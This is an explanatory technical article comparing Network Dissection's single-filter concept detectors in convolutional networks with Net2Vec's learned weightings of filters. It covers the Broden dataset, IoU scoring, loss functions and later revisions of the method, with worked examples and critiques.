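# Concepts as learned combinations of convolutional filters, compared with single best-filter detectors

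## How is a single filter judged to detect a concept?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that passes a picture through a stack of layers to produce an answer such as "dog" or "kitchen". Each layer contains filters, which are small learned pattern detectors. Training adjusts the numbers inside every filter until the network's answers are right. Nobody decides beforehand what each filter will respond to, so people have to examine the trained network to find out how it represents dogs.

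Researchers have looked for a concept such as "dog" in a network in two ways. One is to search a layer for the single filter whose responses line up best with the dogs in a set of pictures. The other is to learn a weight for every filter in the layer, so that the weighted sum of their responses lines up with the dogs. These weights form a vector that represents the concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known version of the search. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) developed the weighting and compared it with the single filter. That comparison depends on how one decides that a single filter detects dogs, which involves several choices.

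A concept, in this literature, is a visual category that people name and label in images: a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene.

### Filters and activation maps

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter in a network's first layer is a small block of weights. In AlexNet, a 2012 network that both studies probe heavily, the block is 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant $b$:

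$$z_{ij} = b + \sum_{u,v,c} w_{uvc}\; x_{si+u,\;sj+v,\;c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position, $s$ is the step in pixels between positions (4 in AlexNet's first layer), $u$ and $v$ run over the block, and $c$ runs over the three colours. The network then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero: $a_{ij} = \max(0, z_{ij})$. A large number means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Repeating the sum at every position gives a grid of numbers, the filter's activation map for that image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps.

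Filters in later layers do the same arithmetic on the activation maps of the previous layer instead of on pixels. A filter in the fifth layer responds to combinations of the patterns that the fourth layer detects, and each number in its map depends on a large patch of the original image, called its receptive field.

The maps also get coarser with depth, so those from the last layers can show roughly where a dog is but not its outline. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, and an 11-pixel block that moves 4 pixels at a time fits into $(227-11)/4+1 = 55$ positions along each side. Pooling layers after the first and second convolutional layers keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which cuts the grid to 27 by 27 and then to 13 by 13. Each of the 256 filters in conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer, therefore produces 169 numbers for an image of 51,529 pixels.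 The last convolutional layers of two deeper networks from 2014 have similar grids, which Fong and Vedaldi give as 14 by 14 for VGG-16 and 7 by 7 for GoogLeNet.

A filter can "detect" a dog in two senses. In segmentation, its map marks the dog's pixels, with high numbers where the dog is and low numbers elsewhere. In classification, the map only indicates whether the image contains a dog. A filter can do well at one task and badly at the other. If it responds only to muzzles, it indicates quite reliably that a dog is present but marks only a small part of the animal. Network Dissection scores filters on segmentation, while Net2Vec tests both tasks.

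### Broden, the labelled images

Measuring how well a filter marks a concept's pixels requires images in which those pixels are already labeled. Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden) for this purpose by combining five existing datasets: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that it has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the slides for a talk on the work. Broden is a probe dataset, meaning that researchers run its images through a trained network to record the activations.

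| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

The concept counts in the table add up to 1,376, more than 1,197, probably because one label can belong to several categories. "Door", for instance, can name an object in a room or a part of a car. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released handles this by giving each label a primary category, the one in which it has the greatest coverage.

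A pixel in Broden can have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a pixel on a black cat as "left front cat leg", Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black". A program assigned each pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images.

Because of this merging, a single part label can cover quite different things, which developers at Continental, the car-parts company, list among the dataset's drawbacks. A person, a cat and a train all have a "head", and a person and a chair both have an "arm". A filter that responded perfectly to human heads would lose points on every train. Bau and colleagues themselves point out that a filter also scores badly, however consistent it is, if it responds to something Broden has no label for.

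### The procedure

Network Dissection scores each filter on how well it segments each concept. For the 256 filters of conv5 and 1,197 concepts, that makes 306,432 pairs. The method requires no training and doesn't change the network.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the activation map $A_k(\mathbf{x})$ of each filter $k$ for each image $\mathbf{x}$.
2. Gather all the numbers that filter $k$ produced, over all positions and all images, and find the cutoff $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. A conv5 filter in AlexNet produces about 10.7 million numbers on Broden, of which some 53,000 lie above its cutoff. That is less than one position per image on average.
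3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Each original value goes at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form a yes-or-no mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.
5. Compare the mask with the region $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ that carries the label for concept $c$, and compute the intersection over union, or IoU.
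6. If a filter's IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, call the filter a detector of that concept. If several concepts pass, the filter takes the name of the highest-scoring one.

Every filter has its own cutoff, so a filter whose activations run high in general gets no advantage from that.

IoU divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose a filter's map for one image is the 4-by-4 grid $A$ below and the filter's cutoff is 6. (The example skips the enlargement.) The mask $M$ has a 1 wherever $A$ reaches the cutoff, and $L$ has a 1 wherever someone labelled a dog.

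$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\2&7&8&1\\0&9&7&3\\0&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mask covers 4 cells, the dog covers 6, and they share 2. Together they cover $4+6-2=8$ cells, so the IoU is $2/8 = 0.25$. The two cells that the filter marked outside the dog and the four dog cells that it missed both lower the score.

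That figure belongs to one image, and the name for it is individual IoU. Network Dissection adds up the areas over many images and divides once at the end:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

Fong and Vedaldi call this kind of score set IoU. Suppose that in another image the dog covers 5 cells and the filter marks a single cell outside it. The IoU for that image is 0, but the set IoU over the two images is $(2+0)/(8+6) \approx 0.14$. A filter that marks large dogs well can therefore get a passing score even if it marks no part of the dog in many other images.

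The score also depends on which images are counted. Bau and colleagues include every image with at least one label of the same category as the concept, so for "dog" they count any image with a labelled object. Suppose a third image has a sofa but no dog, and the filter marks 2 cells on it. This image adds nothing to the top of the fraction and 2 to the bottom, so the score falls to $2/16 = 0.125$.

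### How many filters pass

The number of object detectors depends heavily on the network. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba reported counts for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet, a network more than a hundred layers deep. They dissected versions trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 mostly object classes, and versions trained on Places, whose classes are scenes such as kitchen and coast.

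| Network | Trained on | Filters in layer | Object detectors | Distinct object concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

Many filters detect the same concept. In the ImageNet-trained ResNet, 858 filters detect 75 concepts, an average of more than eleven filters per concept. The most common concept is "dog" in both ImageNet-trained networks, "water" in the Places-trained AlexNet, and "airplane" in the Places-trained ResNet. Because of this duplication, Bau and colleagues compare networks by their number of "unique detectors", which counts each detected concept once.

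By that measure, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the study, rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet (another very deep design), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that depth helps. But the ranking doesn't separate depth from width, because ResNet's last layer has 2,048 filters and AlexNet's has 256. Places-trained AlexNet covers 40 object concepts, and ResNet covers 84. When Zhou and colleagues divide the number of distinct concepts by the number of filters, VGG ranks first.

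In a test of layer width, tripling AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters and replacing the layers after it with a simpler classifier produced many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Increasing the number further to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few new concepts.

Within one network, the kind of concept that filters detect changes with depth. For AlexNet trained on Places, the clearest numbers come from raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at the image patches to which each filter responded most strongly and judged whether a short written description fitted them. Zhou and colleagues counted a filter as interpretable if raters accepted its description, and sorted the interpretable filters by category. They then showed raters the Network Dissection labels for the same filters, mixed in with the human-written descriptions.

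| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable to raters | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human description accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
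| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects dominate the late ones, and the automatic labels show the same trend. The last row is a fair measure of how far to trust a label. At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the labels for filters that people could describe, but at conv1 they accepted barely a third. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, which has few words for low-level patterns. Some mismatches are differences of description rather than mistakes. For one conv4 filter, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the procedure chose "crosswalk".

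*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later found the same shift towards objects in a VGG-16 network trained on Places, using an updated dissection procedure. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the filters matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most parts in any layer. The network was trained only to tell scenes apart, and none of its training labels named an object.

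The training task strongly affects the number and kind of detectors a network learns. Networks trained on Places have more distinct detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because scenes consist of many objects, so detecting objects helps to recognise scenes. Bau and colleagues also dissected self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels. The tasks were restoring the colours of a grey image, reassembling a scrambled one, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and all had far fewer distinct detectors than the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. The colour-restoring network, whose inputs are grey, had almost no colour detectors. These results fit Bau and colleagues' hypothesis that filters come to represent the concepts their task requires.

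AlexNets trained from different random starting points had similar numbers of detectors, but other training choices made a difference. Removing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer to speed up training, sharply reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

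### How low the bar is

An IoU of 0.04 is a weak match. If a filter's mask and the labelled regions had equal areas, less than 8% of each would lie inside the other. Each filter is also tested against 1,197 concepts, which gives it many chances to pass the threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is "surprisingly low" and is given without justification, and adds that even the best filters shown reach only about 0.3.

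Both points are correct. Another claim in the same critique, that only a small fraction of ResNet's filters meet even this standard, doesn't match the printed counts, in which 774 of 2,048 filters (38%) meet it for objects alone. The claim would fit the 84 distinct object concepts better.

Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by reporting that changing it alters how many filters count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks but does little to justify the absolute counts. For example, the count of 81 object detectors among AlexNet's 256 filters depends on the threshold of 0.04 as much as on the network. Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the counts, because random combinations of the same filters pass the threshold for far fewer concepts.

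Typical scores sit well above the bar and far below 1. Among the examples in the slides by Zhou and colleagues, a car filter in Places-trained AlexNet reaches 0.13 and a road filter 0.15. In the colour-restoring network a filter whose best match is "tree" scores 0.039 and so misses being a detector by a thousandth. On the website for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show the best-matching filters for five objects in three networks trained on Places. These are the top scores:

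| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

Even for the train filter, which scores 0.293, less than half of the mask would overlap the trains if the two covered equal areas. The overlap is low partly because the procedure has each filter mark 0.5% of all positions, whether the concept is a doorknob or the sky, and partly because the grids are coarse.

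A filter could still be a good detector in the other sense, and reliably indicate whether an image contains the object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using filters in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. They measured each filter's hit rate, which is the share of images of the object on which it responds above a threshold, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of other images on which it does so. They found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates. This does not contradict Network Dissection's results, because it never scored filters on that task, but it does count against the everyday reading of "dog detector" as a filter that responds when, and only when, there is a dog.

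### From "which concept?" to "which filter?"

Network Dissection finds the concept that best fits each filter, and most concepts are never chosen. Broden has 584 object concepts, and the Places-trained ResNet has detectors for 84 of them. The procedure does not show whether the network represents the other 500 in some other way.

Fong and Vedaldi start from the concept. For each one they score every filter in the layer and keep the winner:

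$$k^*(c) = \operatorname*{argmax}_k \; \mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{set}}(c;\, M_k,\, \text{train})$$

This is the best single filter for concept $c$. No minimum score is required, so every concept has a best filter, even if that filter detects it poorly. The same filter can be the best for several concepts. The segmentation tests cover 682 Broden concepts. They exclude scenes and textures because those labels apply to whole images rather than regions.

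They keep the 0.5% cutoff but change other parts of the procedure. They apply the cutoff to the small grid and then enlarge the result, whereas Bau and colleagues enlarge first. They do this to make the comparison fair, because their weighted combinations also use grids to which the cutoff has already been applied. To save computing time, they also stretch the grid without placing each value at the centre of its receptive field.

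Their most important statistical change is to choose the filter on the training images and report its score on the validation images. The filter with the highest of 256 scores tends to have done well partly by luck on the images used to choose it, so its score on those same images would be inflated. Bau and colleagues did not split the images this way.

The formulas also differ in a way that Fong and Vedaldi do not list. *Net2Vec* computes set IoU by adding up areas only over images that contain the concept. In the worked example, this would exclude the sofa picture, so the filter's score would stay at 0.14 instead of falling to 0.125. Responding to sofas as well as dogs therefore does not lower a filter's score for dogs, as long as the sofas appear in pictures without dogs. As a result, a best-filter score from *Net2Vec* is not directly comparable with a detector score from *Network Dissection*.

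## How is a concept learned as a weighting of many filters?

AlexNet's conv5 layer has 256 filters, and the Broden dataset has 1,197 concepts. If each filter represented a different concept, the layer could cover about a fifth of them. Fong and Vedaldi cite this kind of mismatch as a reason to expect networks to represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters.

### Where the idea came from

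A few studies before *Net2Vec* had already found that combinations of filters worked well. Fong and Vedaldi report that Agrawal, Girshick and Malik showed in 2014 that most object classes in PASCAL VOC, a standard image-recognition benchmark, need more than a few filters for good classification. In 2015, Wang and colleagues found that clusters of activations from a whole layer detected object parts better than single filters.

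Researchers learn a combination of filters by training a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, while keeping the network fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio attached probes to every layer of two image classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. They found that the probes separated the classes better at deeper layers. *Net2Vec* trains a probe for each Broden concept and studies the learned weights as well as the accuracy.

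Kim and colleagues developed a similar method, concept activation vectors, at about the same time. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) compares it with Net2Vec. Kim and colleagues train a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, to separate images that show the concept from images that don't. The classifier takes a layer's entire output as input, so for AlexNet's conv5 it would need a weight for each filter at each position, or $256 \times 169 = 43{,}264$ weights. Net2Vec uses the same 256 weights at every position, so it can outline a concept as well as detect it. Kim and colleagues intended their vectors mainly for testing how sensitive a network's outputs are to a concept.

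### The segmentation model

Net2Vec's segmentation model starts from the same grids of ones and zeros as its single-filter search, with a 1 wherever filter $k$ exceeds its cutoff $T_k$. The model multiplies each grid by a learned weight $w_k$, adds up the results position by position, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$M(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{I}\big(A_k(\mathbf{x}) > T_k\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

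$K$ is the number of filters in the layer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ is the concept vector.

A position counts as part of the concept if $M$ is above one half. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the model marks every position where the weighted sum is positive. The sigmoid doesn't affect that decision, but it matters during training, which needs an output that changes smoothly with the weights.

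*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, describes the model as a 1×1 convolution, a filter one position wide and one position high. This filter combines the responses of all the layer's filters at a single position, whereas ordinary filters in AlexNet combine a small block of neighbouring positions. Learning a concept vector is therefore much like adding one more filter on top of the layer and training it to detect the concept.

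Suppose a layer has three filters. Filter A responds to animal snouts, B to fur, and C to cats' faces. For "dog", training has produced the weights 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0. One picture shows a dog beside a cat, and six positions cover it:

| Position | A | B | C | Weighted sum | $M$ | Marked as dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's muzzle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 | yes |
| Dog's back | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | yes |
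| Dog's leg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| Cat's nose | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| Cat's forehead | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| Cat's cheek | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |

The cat's nose passes filter A's cutoff, so A alone would have marked it as dog. Filter C's weight of −3.0 outweighs A's 2.0 and cancels the match. The same weight cancels B's match on the forehead. On the cheek, A and B add up to 3.5, which is more than C's weight can cancel, so the model wrongly marks the cheek as dog.

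Filter B, the best single filter in this example, marks two of the three dog positions and two cat positions, so its IoU is $2/5 = 0.4$. The combination marks the same two dog positions but only one cat position, so its IoU is $2/4 = 0.5$. The whole gain comes from filter C, which a search for the best single filter would have discarded because its own IoU with "dog" is zero.

### One filter as a special case

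If one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, the weighted sum is 1 where that filter passes its cutoff and 0 elsewhere. $M$ is then 0.73 or 0.50, respectively, and thresholding it at one half recovers the filter's own mask. Fong and Vedaldi therefore present the single-filter detector as a special case of the weighted model. In principle, the best weighting cannot do worse than the best filter on the images used for fitting, because the available weightings include every single filter.

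The match is exact on the 13-by-13 grid, but enlarging the grid to the size of the labels can break it. Fong and Vedaldi's single-filter script, adapted from code by Bau and colleagues, enlarges the grid of ones and zeros and then keeps the pixels above 0.5. Rabold and colleagues report that the weighted model also enlarges before applying its threshold, but that threshold is a sum of zero, so any pixel with a trace of the filter's response passes. Around one isolated position, bilinear interpolation leaves values above 0 over an area of four grid cells, but values above 0.5 over only about 0.6 of a cell. The weighted model can therefore mark a much larger area with the same filter.

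The difference in the enlargement may explain a discrepancy that Fong and Vedaldi point out in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*. When they train the weighted model on only one filter, its score can differ from that of the best single filter. They attribute this to the two procedures sometimes picking different filters, and to the weighted model also learning a number by which to multiply the filter's response. The second reason is doubtful, since multiplying a sum by a positive number cannot change its sign.

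### What the formula cannot do

The segmentation model has no bias term (a constant added to the sum). The sum is therefore zero at any position where no filter passes its cutoff, and the model cannot mark that position whatever the weights are. The dog's leg in the example is one such position.

These empty positions must be common because the cutoffs are so strict. Each filter exceeds its cutoff at 0.5% of positions, so with 256 filters, an average of $256 \times 0.005 = 1.28$ are on at any position. If filters responded independently, 28% of positions would have none on. In practice, many filters respond to the same things, so their responses overlap, which probably leaves more positions empty.

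The limit is tighter in early layers. The version of AlexNet that Fong and Vedaldi probe has 64 filters in conv1, so an average of 0.32 filters respond strongly at each position. Even if no two filters responded strongly at the same place, at least 68% of positions across the dataset would have no strong response. Enlarging the activation maps blurs each response into its surroundings and fills some gaps, but a wide stretch of sky with no strong responses stays unmarked.

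The average of 1.28 also means that the combination at any one position usually involves few filters. A vector with 256 weights works largely by combining filters that mark different parts of the concept, such as one for the muzzle and another for the back. Negative weights remove some of the false matches.

The cutoff also discards how strongly a filter responds. An activation just above $T_k$ contributes as much as one ten times higher, and one just below it contributes nothing. The model makes a separate prediction at each position, so it uses information from neighbouring positions only if the filters' receptive fields include it.

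### Training the weights

Fong and Vedaldi use stochastic gradient descent to train a separate vector of weights for each concept with labelled regions. For each batch of 64 images, the program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, an error score, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It goes through the training images 30 times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.0001, and a momentum of 0.9 carries most of each step over into the next.

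All the training images for a concept contain that concept, so the weights for "dog" depend on what distinguishes dogs from the other things in pictures of dogs. A photograph of a cat but no dog has no influence on these weights. In the example above, filter C could get its negative weight only from pictures that show both animals.

Most concepts fill a small part of the picture, so a model that marked nothing would be right about most pixels. To counter this, the loss gives the concept's pixels a larger weight, $\alpha$, and the background's pixels a smaller one, $1-\alpha$, where $1-\alpha$ is the average share of the image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 10% of their pictures on average, each dog pixel counts 0.9 and each background pixel 0.1, and the two groups have equal weight overall. With $L_c$ equal to 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss for the $N$ training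 images is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\;\sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big[\alpha\, M L_c + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-L_c)\Big]$$

Fong and Vedaldi call this a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but binary cross-entropy has $\log M$ and $\log(1-M)$ where their loss has $M$ and $1-M$. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, took a loss of the same form from the Net2Vec source code, so the missing logarithms aren't a misprint. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call this loss a "pseudo-BCE" and warn that it sacrifices convexity.

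A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting weights leads towards the lowest value. True cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a model like this one. Without the logarithms, the surface can have flat stretches and separate dips, so the result can depend on the starting weights.

The flat stretches appear where the model is most wrong. The table shows how strongly one dog pixel pushes the weighted sum upwards under each loss, leaving out the factor $\alpha$:

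| Model's output $M$ for a dog pixel | Push with logarithms, $1-M$ | Push without, $M(1-M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

True cross-entropy corrects worse mistakes more strongly. Without the logarithms, a dog pixel that the model rates at 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence it would otherwise have, and training may never correct the error. A possible benefit of omitting them is that a few wrongly labelled pixels cannot dominate the training.

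The missing logarithms also change what the output means. The model has to give the same output at all positions where exactly the same filters are on. If a share $q$ of these positions lies on dogs, the best output with logarithms is an intermediate value that rises with $q$. Without logarithms, the best output is as close to 1 as possible if $q$ exceeds $1-\alpha$, and as close to 0 as possible otherwise. So a segmentation output of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the position shows a dog.

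The size weighting also pushes the model towards marking far too much of the image when the concept is small, which lowers IoU, and restoring the logarithms would not fix this. If dogs cover 10% of their pictures, both losses favour marking a group of positions as soon as more than 10% of it lies on dogs. For a part that covers 1% of the image, the threshold is 1%. Groups share weights, so the model can't follow this rule exactly. Fong and Vedaldi report that training was unstable for objects averaging less than 1% of the image.

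Schwalbe and Schels compared losses on a small problem. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of German traffic sign and then tried to locate digits, such as the 3 on speed-limit signs, from its third convolutional block. Their probe covered a window of 3 by 4 positions because a single position was too small to distinguish digits such as 3 and 5, whose lower halves look the same. They averaged a smoothed version of set IoU over ten runs. They first trained the "pretrained" weights to tell windows with the digit from windows without it.

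| Loss, for the digit 3 | Pretrained weights | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Without logarithms | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Without logarithms, size-weighted | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Smoothed IoU used directly as the loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

True cross-entropy did better than the loss without logarithms when both had a good starting point, but it failed almost as badly from scratch. Convexity alone therefore does not guarantee a useful vector. The vector that minimizes a loss may not be the one with the highest IoU, and Schwalbe and Schels suspect that cross-entropy is poorly matched to the goal. They also found size-weighted cross-entropy numerically unstable. These results come from one digit in one small network, and the probe was of a different kind from Net2Vec's.

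Mikriukov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the starting point matters. They kept the loss without logarithms but fitted each vector to a single image, using 950 images and several networks, and counted a run as a failure if its IoU was 0. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, 96.6% of runs failed when all the weights started at 1, and 1.2% failed when they started at 0. Both sets of runs used the same images, so bad labels or tiny objects cannot explain the gap. Starting at 0 was usually the safest choice, but in an early layer of SWIN, another image network, 96.7% of runs that started at 0 failed, compared with 54.3% of those that started at 1.

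### A separate vector for classification

For classification, Net2Vec learns vectors for 1,189 concepts, including the scenes and textures that the segmentation tests leave out. (Eight scenes drop out because they have no validation images.) The model averages each filter's activation map over all $H \times W$ positions, weights the averages, and adds a bias $b$:

$$f(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w},b)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{k,ij}(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

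This step uses no cutoffs, so weak activations count too, but averaging discards their location. In conv5, a filter that reaches 16.9 at one position and 0 at the other 168 averages 0.1, the same as a filter that responds at 0.1 everywhere. Faint responses from the rest of the image can easily obscure the response to a small dog in a corner.

The training images differ as well. Fong and Vedaldi draw images with and without the concept equally often, since otherwise the model could score well on a rare concept by always predicting that it is absent. They also test on a balanced set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Pictures of cats without dogs now affect the weights for "dog". Objects that often appear with dogs also affect these weights, because a filter that responds to leashes can help predict a dog without responding to any part of one.

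The classification loss is true cross-entropy, including the logarithms, so the doubts about convexity apply only to the segmentation vectors. According to Fong and Vedaldi, the learning rate for classification starts at 0.1, a thousand times the rate for segmentation, and drops to 0.01 after 15 of the 30 passes. Each concept with labelled regions ends up with two vectors per layer, and there is no reason to expect them to be alike.

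### Choosing the top filters

A vector with 256 non-zero weights doesn't show how many filters a concept needs, since many of the weights may contribute next to nothing. To find out, Fong and Vedaldi borrow a procedure from Agrawal, Girshick and Malik:

1. Learn weights for all the filters in the layer.
2. Rank the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and keep the top $F$.
3. Discard the old weights and learn new ones for those $F$ filters alone, with a new bias in the case of classification.
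4. Measure the accuracy, and repeat for other values of $F$.

Ignoring the sign in step 2 lets a filter such as C in the example stay in the set. Step 3 has to relearn the weights because each one depends on the others. If C drops out, the weights learned for A and B alongside it may be too high. Fong and Vedaldi try eleven values of $F$ from 1 to 224 for segmentation in conv5, and sixteen values from 1 to 128 for classification in the last three layers.

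The top $F$ filters may not be the best set of $F$ filters. Two filters that respond to nearly the same thing can split a large weight between them, and both may then be left out of the top $F$ even though either one alone would have been valuable. Finding the best set by brute force is impractical because there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 filters from 256. The procedure gives an upper estimate of how many filters are needed to reach a given accuracy, because a better set might reach it with fewer.

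For classification, differences in the size of filters' activations also distort the ranking, because the model weights the raw values. A filter whose activations are typically ten times smaller needs ten times the weight to have the same effect, so it ranks higher without contributing more. Segmentation avoids this problem because the cutoffs turn every filter's output into ones and zeros.

The method for selecting the single filter used in the comparison differs between segmentation and classification. In segmentation, it is the best filter found by searching the whole layer. In classification, it is the filter with the largest weight in the full combination, retrained by itself with $F=1$. A search might have found a better one, so the classification test may understate what a single filter can do.

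### How the recipe changed

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) presents the best-known revision of the method. Schwalbe worked at Continental on the safety of automated driving, which requires checking whether a pedestrian detector represents arms, legs and other body parts. The original method did badly on parts, with an average set IoU below 0.05. Schwalbe points out that a model can reach this score by marking every pixel of every image.

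Schwalbe kept the 1×1 convolution but gave it a bias $b_c$ and removed the cutoffs. The mask, before the usual cut at one half, becomes

$$M(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{enlarge}\Big(b_c+\sum_k w_k A_k(\mathbf{x})\Big)\Big)$$

The cutoffs were dropped because finding the top 0.5% of a filter's activations meant loading the activations for the whole dataset at once, which is not feasible for large networks. Dropping them had no noticeable effect on test performance. It also removes the problem of empty positions, because weak responses now add to the sum and a position with no response gets the value of the bias.

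The size-weighted loss also needed an expensive pass through the data to calculate $\alpha$. Schwalbe replaced it with the Dice loss, which for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}} = 1-\frac{2\sum M L_c}{\sum M+\sum L_c}$$

The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For a mask of 4 cells and a dog of 6 cells that share 2, it is $4/10 = 0.4$, while the IoU is 0.25. The two measures always rank masks in the same order, so training now optimizes nearly the same quantity as the final score. Correctly ignored background adds nothing to the coefficient, so small concepts need no special weighting. If a model marks the whole image when the concept covers 1% of it, the Dice loss is 0.98, close to the worst possible. Under Net2Vec's loss, the same mask would get half of the best achievable score, the same as an empty mask.

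Schwalbe also switched from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 8 images, training needed at most five passes. The tests used Broden images of five body parts and several layers of AlexNet and VGG16. Schwalbe first chose the optimiser, then the batch size and learning rate, and finally the loss. This is a sensible way to find good settings, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement on parts came from each change.

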